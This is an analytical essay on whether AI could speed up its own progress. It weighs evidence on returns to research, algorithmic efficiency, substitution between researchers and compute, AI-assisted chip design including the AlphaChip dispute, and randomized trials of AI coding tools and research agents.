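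Spending on drug research rose ninefold in real terms between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Research productivity was down 11-fold by 2007, but only fivefold by 2014. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by scientific publications and output by years of life saved. Each clinical trial publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, the productivity of cancer research had risen. Research in a field can apparently get easier before it gets harder, so we can't infer from a long-run decline in older fields which phase AI research is in.

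### Falling productivity with high returns

Moore's law is the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but its returns to research (*r*) are very high. Dividing the 35% growth in chip density by the 6.8% growth in research effort gives an *r* of about 5. This is far above 1, the level at which fully automated research would begin to speed itself up if effort rose one for one with the technology.

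The two findings are compatible because research productivity falls whenever β, the exponent for how much harder improvement becomes, is above zero. For transistors β is only about 0.2, so each doubling makes the next one about 15% harder. If each doubling also doubled research effort, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and progress would accelerate. Measured research productivity would then fall even faster than it did historically, because the technology would be advancing faster. A steep decline in research productivity is therefore what we should expect during an explosion.

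The next table converts some of these estimates of β into *r*. The economists assume that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, in which case *r* is 1/β.

| Case | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields (seed research only), 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
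| Wheat yields (including crop protection), 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Sales of listed US companies, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Market value of the same kind of companies, over three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell more slowly in the whole economy than in semiconductors, but returns to research effort were much lower because the economy's productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year. Returns were well below 1 in most of the cases. Self-improvement will fade if AI research resembles crop breeding, but may not if it resembles chip design. The economists chose cases where they could match a measure of output to a measure of effort, so the low returns in most of them don't indicate what the returns to AI research will be.

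The estimate of *r* for Moore's law depends on whose research is counted. Research effort across the industry rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how conglomerates and companies with other products are treated. Intel's alone rose 347-fold, since the company was tiny in 1971. Across these measures, *r* ranges from about 2.6 to 7.3. Every value is above 1, so the qualitative result is fairly secure for transistor counts.

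The figure is less secure when applied to what people want from transistors. Suppose a doubling of transistors makes computers only 10% more useful for some purpose. Usefulness then grows by about 4.8% a year, and *r* for usefulness is 0.7 instead of 5. Anyone who applies the figure to AI has to argue that the technology and its usefulness in research rise together.

The high return measured for chips is also difficult to apply to self-improvement. Chip designers use computers, but the economists measure research effort by dividing spending by wages, so a laboratory that buys a thousand times as much computing for the same money shows no rise in effort. Any contribution of better chips to chip research therefore appears as a lower β. Part of the high return may already come from this feedback loop, and a forecast that adds the loop again would count it twice.

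A newer study disputes the interpretation of the economy-wide decline. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), the study used US Census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the effect of research on productivity had risen sharply. It infers that research also goes out of date faster, as competitors overtake one another. On this account, researchers are finding useful ideas more easily, but a larger share of those ideas only replaces what rivals found a few years earlier. Bloom and colleagues had also mentioned the possibility that established companies do more research to defend their market position. If so, some of the fall in research productivity is due to competition and is weak evidence of how hard the remaining problems are.

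### Signs in the whole economy

If self-improving technology were about to transform the economy, signs of it might appear in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus works out what those signs would be. He considers an economy in which computers and software can replace labour easily enough that they take over more and more of production. Growth then speeds up because machines can produce more machines. In one simulation, where the technology improves by 10% a year and the number of workers stays constant, growth takes about 70 years to become extremely fast.

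Nordhaus proposed six tests, and three of them gave evidence against an approaching singularity. American productivity growth had slowed since its peak in the 1950s, the stock of capital had fallen slightly relative to output, and he found no sign of large unmeasured gains outside the information technology industries. A fourth test was inconclusive because estimates of how easily capital replaces labour were too close to the threshold. The other two were weakly positive. Computers and software made up a growing share of capital, and capital's share of income was rising, but only by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate it would take until about 2100 to reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation.

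This calculation's weakness is that it extends a straight line, while the theory predicts a curve. The early decades of Nordhaus's own simulation look fairly ordinary. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum discussion of the paper, objected that the tests rely on a small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change. The commenter still counted the results as some evidence against a singularity soon, which seems about right.

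Economists at Stanford now repeat three of the tests every month and have added others. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated two of 12 indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have both been rising for a long time. The method compares recent values with a level fixed in 2010, so an old trend can score as strong evidence just by continuing. Growth in output and in two measures of productivity showed no break.

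The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had sounded more optimistic in February, when he estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). One good year is within the range of normal fluctuation, and the lab's tracker still listed labour productivity as neutral five months later.

If an AI company's models were speeding up its own research but had not yet changed much outside the company, none of these indicators would show it. The indicators are better evidence about the slower feedback loop through revenue and investment.

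### Returns to research in software

Software is closer to AI than corn is. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate *r* for computer chess, several other kinds of software, and the productivity of the American economy. All three worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, so although the method comes from outside the AI risk literature, the researchers already had an interest in the question.

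Researchers have compared four methods of estimating returns to research effort. The simplest divides one growth rate by the other, as in the calculation for Moore's law. The second fits Jones's equation by linear regression, which works well if there are enough data. The last two treat progress as partly random. One finds the parameters that make the observed history most likely, and the other combines the data with prior expectations. This last method is useful when data are scarce, but its answer then depends more on those expectations.

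Their chess data show why randomness matters. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have been improving since 2013. Its efficiency, meaning how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one, rises steadily with small fluctuations and then jumps in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. A researcher who ended the series in 2019 would estimate a lower growth rate than one who ended it in 2021, and neither would know how often to expect such jumps.

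The bigger problem is deciding what counts as research effort. For a chess program, it could be the few people who work on the best engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. Suppose efficiency grows by 20% a year, the small group by 40% and the large group by 10%. Then *r* is 0.5 if we count the small group and 2 if we count the large one. The problem is worst in young fields, where the small group starts from almost nothing, as Intel did. Counting only people also leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments, so the researchers get credit for what the extra machines made possible.

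Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should, at a minimum, explain progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. They report that the available measures often fail this test. These failures don't show that research is useless, because effort and efficiency both tend to rise smoothly, which makes it hard to tell how much one depends on the other.

Unsurprisingly, then, the results for software disagree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarize the Epoch estimates as showing that returns could be high enough for an explosion, but say the evidence is imperfect and varies by context. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work and a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the finding that AI algorithms and other software get harder to improve when the research input stays fixed. That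 means β is above zero, but it doesn't by itself show whether *r* is above or below 1.

### How fast AI algorithms improve

For AI itself, the usual measure of technology is algorithmic efficiency. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had been tripling each year, meaning that training a model of a given capability took a third as much computation as it had the year before. Their figure covers pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later estimates are mostly higher. Among those that Cunningham and colleagues collect, one from 2025 puts the gain across all stages of training at 3.5 times a year, and one by Ho from 2026 puts it at ten times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and other researchers published in December 2025, gave about six times a year. The rise in these estimates is not evidence of acceleration, because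 they cover different stages of training and measure capability differently.

Outsiders also have to guess how much computation companies use. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the overestimates were larger for recent models than for older ones, outsiders have underestimated how fast efficiency is rising. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Only Anthropic can check its figures, and it has a commercial interest in how people see its progress, but it is hard to see how anyone else could supply them.

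To get *r*, we also need the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year, based on estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The table shows the *r* that each efficiency estimate would imply at that rate and, for comparison, at a slower one. The ratios use logarithms because ordinary percentages would distort them when growth is this fast.

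| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort triples each year | r if research effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Most of these values are at or above 1, but the calculation is rougher than the table suggests. The estimate published in 2024 covers progress up to then, while the staff figures cover roughly 2022 to 2025. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, *r* was higher than the table shows. The headcounts include salespeople and managers, and outsiders don't know how the companies divide their research spending. The formula also assumes steady growth, so the ratio will understate the returns if effort has recently jumped and the results have yet to arrive.

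### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) present evidence that the proportion of computation a better algorithm saves depends on the size of the model, which a single rate of efficiency growth doesn't account for. Cunningham and colleagues report that, for pretraining, Gundlach and colleagues estimate progress at 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models.

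For example, suppose an old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of capability and a new one needs only C^0.9. The new method saves a factor of 63 when *C* is 10^18 and about 250 when *C* is 10^24. A company that moved from the first scale to the second by training larger models would measure a fourfold rise in efficiency, even if it discovered nothing further.

This matters for any forecast in which AI improves itself on a fixed number of chips. Such forecasts usually take their rate of progress from the past, but training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If part of the gain in efficiency came from applying old ideas at larger scales, that part would stop when computing power stopped growing. With research effort tripling each year, an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year gives an *r* of 0.8, while a gain of 1.5 times a year gives less than 0.4.

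Progress on fixed chips would probably not drop all the way to the lower rate. There would still be enough chips to train large models, and new methods could still bring the large savings that appear at that scale. We don't know how much of the historical gain came from new ideas and how much from applying old ones at larger scale. There is also some evidence of faster progress among small models. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on the text-prediction measure used in pretraining fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found only at the largest scale.

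### Whether labour can replace experimental compute

If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have no chips for their experiments. But they might also design better experiments and learn more from small ones. Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure which is closer to the truth. They thank readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people concerned with AI risk among other causes, for comments on an earlier draft of their paper.

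They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. When σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The next table shows what happens to research effort if labour and compute start out equally important and only labour increases.

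| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 (just under) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. At a σ of 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double research effort. Growth on fixed chips could then become explosive only if each improvement made the next one easier, which means a negative β. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual condition that *r* exceed 1 applies.

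They infer σ from prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by using much more computing per researcher. If σ is 2.58 and wages double relative to the price of computing, the amount of computing per researcher should rise sixfold. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

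In the first specification, the inputs are researchers and raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, high enough for a large AI workforce to compensate for a shortage of chips. The second specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run on models nearly as large as its largest. These models have grown so much that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. The estimate of σ in this specification is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

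So the same 27 observations support both extremes, depending on whether researchers need a given amount of computing or a given number of large experiments. Better algorithms don't help with the second requirement, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to learn from small experiments stays constant, but AI might improve it.

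The data are too weak to choose between the specifications. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of what they use for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. That ratio of research to training is 27 times higher, though the two sources may define the categories differently. An error in the assumed ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that such a change could make their second estimate badly wrong.

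The assumption that research computing is always a third of training computing causes a further problem in the second specification. It fixes the number of large experiments and puts training computing on both sides of the equation, so the estimate of σ depends only on whether companies with training runs of a given size employed fewer people when wages rose relative to computing prices. They did not, but AI companies were expanding rapidly throughout the period and may have hired as many good researchers as they could find, whatever the wage.

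Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first specification were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The change is only weak evidence against that specification because of how they constructed the data, and the specification relies on somewhat better measurements. They also warn that companies' hiring may affect wages and that they had to estimate many salaries from job advertisements. Each specification's results changed little when they varied the details, so the disagreement comes from the choice of model rather than from a few odd observations.

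A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models how AI could replace human researchers but explicitly excludes the possibility that a shortage of computing power prevents an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI agents as the extra labour would reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

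## The use of AI in chip design

AI could ease a shortage of experimental compute by helping to design better chips. This is the most literal version of Good's argument, since machines would be designing machines. The improvement is recursive only if the better chips then help produce a better design system.

### From architecture to manufacture

Engineers start with a chip's architecture, meaning which processing units and memories it has and how they work together. They then describe the circuits in a hardware language that resembles program code, and simulate them to look for errors. Software translates the description into logic gates, and other software positions the gates and wires them together. Engineers then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory usually takes several months to make the first chips, which then need packaging and testing.

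*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with a team of hundreds. Checking for errors often accounts for more than half of the spending, because one tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. Krishna, Krishna and Chin work at Verkor, a company developing an AI design agent, so they have an interest in making the usual process look slow.

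Software has done much of the translating, placing and wiring in chip design since the 1980s. In 1983, researchers at IBM published simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and accepts changes that make it worse less and less often. Historical growth rates for hardware therefore already reflect decades of computer-aided design.

### How AlphaChip works

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes how Google researchers applied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to floorplanning. This part of chip layout includes deciding where to put large blocks such as memories. The researchers wrote that it had defied automation for five decades and took engineers months.

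*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a Google preprint, describes a program that divides a chip's area into a grid and groups the small gates into clusters. A neural network places the large blocks one at a time, and then a conventional method adds the clusters. The program scores the layout on estimated wire length, crowding of components and congestion of wires. The network receives a reward for a good score and adjusts its later choices. It can also practise on other designs first, and the preprint reported that it got faster and better as it saw more of them.

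The *Nature* paper claimed that in under six hours the method produced floorplans that matched or beat people's in power consumption, performance and area. Google later named the method AlphaChip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip laid out a growing share of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, over three generations (v5e, v5p and Trillium). The company's graphs show that AlphaChip's layouts used about 3%, 4.5% and 6% less wire than the human design team's in those generations.

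Using less wire can save power and make signals arrive sooner, but using 6% less wire in some blocks doesn't improve the whole chip by 6%. Trillium had 4.7 times the peak performance of TPU v5e, and Google attributed the increase to larger multiplication units and a higher clock speed.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

By 2022, a group at Google had claimed in an internal study that simulated annealing did better than the *Nature* method. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, had praised the paper in a commentary for *Nature*. His group then tried to reproduce the method, using the partial code Google had released and reconstructing some missing pieces. They also found that annealing did better, and Kahng retracted his commentary in 2023.

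In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) compared the two evaluations and concluded that Google's method was slower than commercial software and simulated annealing, and produced worse layouts than either of them or human designers. No reinforcement-learning method reached the top five in an open research contest that year.

*Nature* opened an investigation and in September 2023 warned readers that the performance claims were in question. Google says the journal finished the investigation in April 2024 and "found entirely in our favor" (Data Center Dynamics, *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*). In September 2024, the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Markov replied that none of the major concerns had been addressed. An editorial investigation can clear researchers without showing that others can reproduce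 their results.

In November 2024, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objecting that Kahng's group had not first trained the network on other chips, had used a twentieth of the data-collecting processes and half the graphics processors, had stopped training too early and had used outdated test designs. They also pointed to AlphaChip's use in Google's own products. Both sides had commercial interests, since Google uses AlphaChip and Markov was by then working for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

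Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated the tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023; peer-reviewed revision 2025), with most of these objections in mind. They used the network that Google had trained on 20 TPU blocks and then released, increased the number of data-collecting processes about tenfold, doubled the recommended amount of training and added more modern designs. On the only TPU-era test block that Google has made public, their run of AlphaChip scored better than Google's reference run, which suggests that they ran it properly, but annealing scored better than both.

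The results for one of their larger designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, show how the methods differ.

| Method | Score used as reward (lower is better) | Wire length | Power | Total lateness of signals | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.97 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
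| Commercial tool | 1.02 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 322 ns | under 12 hours of work |

The human layout has the worst score in the table but is better than AlphaChip's on every measure of the resulting circuit. Among 30 good layouts of another design, Cheng and colleagues found that the score had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with final wire length and 0.05 with the worst signal delay. AlphaChip was optimising a score only loosely related to chip quality, which is the risk Salvaggio saw in automatic checks.

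AlphaChip beat annealing on total signal lateness in more than half of the nine main tests, and training on other chips first let it handle a large design on which training from scratch failed. But Cheng and colleagues found that human experts and annealing did better overall with far less computing, and as of November 2025 they knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. Google could strengthen its case by releasing its production comparisons, but the public evidence so far favours the critics' view that AlphaChip does not beat the best alternatives.

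The size of the differences matters more for recursive self-improvement than which tool did better. The commercial tool's layout of BlackParrot used 3% less power than AlphaChip's, and the largest saving in any of the nine tests was about 8%. Better placement is useful, but there is little left to gain from it.

### Arithmetic circuits

Nvidia's researchers used reinforcement learning on a smaller problem, the design of adders and similar circuits. Their system, PrefixRL, described in 2021, adds and removes connections in a circuit, and ordinary design software measures the area and speed of the result. Nvidia said in 2022 that the system's best adder took up 25% less area than a commercial tool's at the same speed, and that the company's Hopper chip contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Even if each of those circuits had 10,000 transistors, a high estimate for an adder, they would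 account for less than 0.2% of the chip's 80 billion transistors.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to suggest changes to code and keeps those that do well in automatic tests. The company has used it mainly on software. According to its 2025 white paper, AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But existing design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, according to the white paper, so the finished chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

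This case comes close to a closed loop. AlphaChip laid out parts of Trillium, Google trained its Gemini 2.0 models on Trillium chips, and AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 to edit a circuit for a later TPU. But the links are very weak, since Google would have had a similar Trillium without AlphaChip. The version of AlphaChip published in *Nature* had no such link to TPUs, because Google trained it on graphics processors.

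### Processors designed by agents in 2026

AI agents can now handle much more of chip design than placing blocks or trimming a circuit. In March 2026 Krishna and colleagues gave Verkor's agent a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor. Within 12 hours it had written the circuit description, built tests, fixed the errors it found and produced several complete layouts. When its tests showed a wrong value in the processor's memory, the agent traced this to instructions that should have been discarded after a jump in the program, and recommended a fix.

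The best version ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz requested, though Verkor stopped the agent before it had finished improving the design. Krishna and colleagues compare the processor's speed to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. Without its memory caches, the processor covers 2,809 square micrometres, while a large AI chip covers around 800 square millimetres, about 280,000 times as much. Verkor also used an academic model of a manufacturing process that no factory offers. The agent carried a design from specification to layout, but this does not show that it could do the same for a leading AI chip in a few days.

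A second Verkor report is more relevant to self-improvement. In it, an agent takes 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. The report is listed in the references of *CHIA* (2026), a paper on agents for hardware research.

In October 2026, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* described agents that tested their processors on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it is made. A person set the goals, suggested major changes such as executing instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design and checking. Their log records 115 simulations and 40 FPGA builds but only four runs on the physical board, so even in this project most of the feedback came from software.

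The most striking performance claim came in November, when a startup said its AI agents had designed a new processor architecture, Frostbite, with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core (Downing, 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*). People chose the 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune the design (TechSpot, 2026, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*). On the other 15, the advantage was 3.83-fold. If 4.59 is an average over all 25, the advantage was about sixfold on the ten tuning programs, and part of the headline figure came from tuning the design to those programs.

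Even a 3.83-fold gain is large, but it is relative to an in-order core, a simple type that executes instructions strictly one after another, and the startup has measured it only before manufacture. Frostbite is also a general-purpose processor, while most AI training runs on specialised chips. The established design-software companies are more cautious. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the agents Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now offer are all subordinate to older tools.

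None of these processors has been manufactured, as far as the published accounts go, so none has trained the next design agent.

### How long one round takes

The best evidence of a shorter design cycle comes from industry. According to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to reach tape-out with Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, compared with the usual 18 to 24 months. The article credits AI with shortening such cycles, but nobody has published an estimate of how long Jalapeño would have taken without AI. Broadcom's experience, the chip's narrow purpose and a great deal of money could also explain much of the difference.

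Suppose design takes 18 months, and manufacturing, testing and installing the chips take another nine. Halving the design time would shorten the cycle from 27 months to 18. Even instant design would leave nine months, and the company would then have to train a model on the new chips before that model could help with the next design. Ord's generation time is especially hard to shorten here because much of the wait is for physical processes.

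Old chips also stay in use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip design typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Developers can therefore improve their models without waiting for better hardware, but a better chip takes years to fully replace its predecessors.

### Better chips and more chips

If AI design were already speeding up hardware progress, the performance of individual chips should be rising faster than before. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which was well before AlphaChip. Even if AlphaChip's reduction in wire length had made the whole of Trillium 6% faster, that gain would equal about six weeks of progress at this rate and would hardly show in the trend.

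Total computing power grows faster than individual chips improve because companies also buy more chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, because each year they had 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as powerful. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful.

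Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The earlier surge followed the release of ChatGPT. Supply now depends on a few companies that make memory, advanced chips and the machines used to manufacture them. In late 2025, Epoch AI considered high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest constraint. An AI agent that designs a processor overnight does not increase memory production, though a design that needed less memory would ease the constraint.

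One measure, performance per dollar, does appear to accelerate. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year until the end of 2025, averaging 49% a year over the whole period. The jump came when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The measure uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, and prices and product cycles affect it as well as design. Nvidia's AI-designed adders can't explain the jump, because they were already in Hopper, the generation that dominated sales when growth was slow.

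No acceleration in these figures can be traced to AI design. AI tools may still have helped keep progress steady as chips became harder to improve. The agents of 2026 could not have affected the figures yet, because their designs have not reached the market. If performance per chip starts to rise faster, it will be hard to tell how much is due to AI unless companies report what their design teams achieve without it.

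## Controlled tests of AI in programming and research

Randomized trials compare the same kind of work with and without AI, a comparison that is missing for chip design. METR ran one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

In the original study, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's later account of a follow-up study (METR, 2026). The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

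The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because it was measured in a few people using the tools of early 2025 and the confidence interval nearly includes zero. The developers' mistaken belief is the more lasting result, and a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains. In a later survey by METR (2026), for example, participants' median estimate was that the value of their work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

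### Trials that found a gain

Earlier trials had found that coding assistants helped programmers. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished in 56% less time, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Cui and colleagues later combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, plus or minus about 20 percentage points, and the less experienced ones gained most.

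The result probably differs from METR's largely because the developers and tasks were different. A freelancer who writes a standard program from scratch can use almost any working code, but a developer who has spent years on a large project already knows where to make a change and has to check that the AI's version follows the project's unwritten conventions. The trials also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted finished code changes, so their figure would rise if developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

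Neither Copilot study was about AI risk, so both are outside evidence in the strict sense, although employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took part in them. METR used a method from medicine and economics, but it studies AI because of the danger AI may pose. It had no obvious reason to want to find a slowdown.

### Why METR could not simply repeat its trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR also considers the figures unreliable.

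Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused problems for the study. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining.

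If developers keep even a few tasks out of a trial, the results can miss most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts nine of them to 19 hours and the tenth to two. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured saving is 5%, but the saving on all ten is 13.5%.

Timing the work had become harder too. Some developers did something else while an agent was busy, so it was unclear how many hours to count. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks its speedup estimates are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, raises the estimated overall speedup from about 6% to about 20% by using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large effects.

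Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as an established gain. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". That claim is stronger than the intervals support, and rests partly on what participants told METR. The slowdown of early 2025 had still probably ended by early 2026, but the size of the gain is unknown, and the models in use today are newer than any in the trial.

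METR has considered assigning each developer, instead of each task, to a group with or without AI. This would stop developers from picking tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to join the group without AI.

### Agents against human experts

Other tests give an AI agent and a human expert the same problem and the same amount of time. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a piece of training code run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents.

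The models behind those scores are now two years old. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several demonstrations from 2026 in which agents beat experts at improving a fixed score. But agents still start fast and then run out of useful ideas sooner than people do.

In July, METR (2026) introduced a measure of this pattern called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Because the horizon is measured in money rather than hours, it includes the cost of experimental compute, which a time limit does not account for.

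METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each code change to conclude that people needed about 16 hours to gain another 1%. It put the cost of that gain at $2,500.

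METR then let six models work on the record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains did not hold up when METR ran their code again, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. METR estimated that people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

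These figures depend heavily on what human progress costs, which METR had to guess.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the bottom row is right, people would have gained only 1% for $10,000, and Opus 4.8 did better. The comparison counts what the agents spent on graphics processors, which was 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but ignores the much smaller sums that contestants spent on theirs. Correcting this would have a limited effect, because at $2,500 per 1%, an agent that stops improving after 1.5% can't have a horizon above $3,750, however cheap its experiments are.

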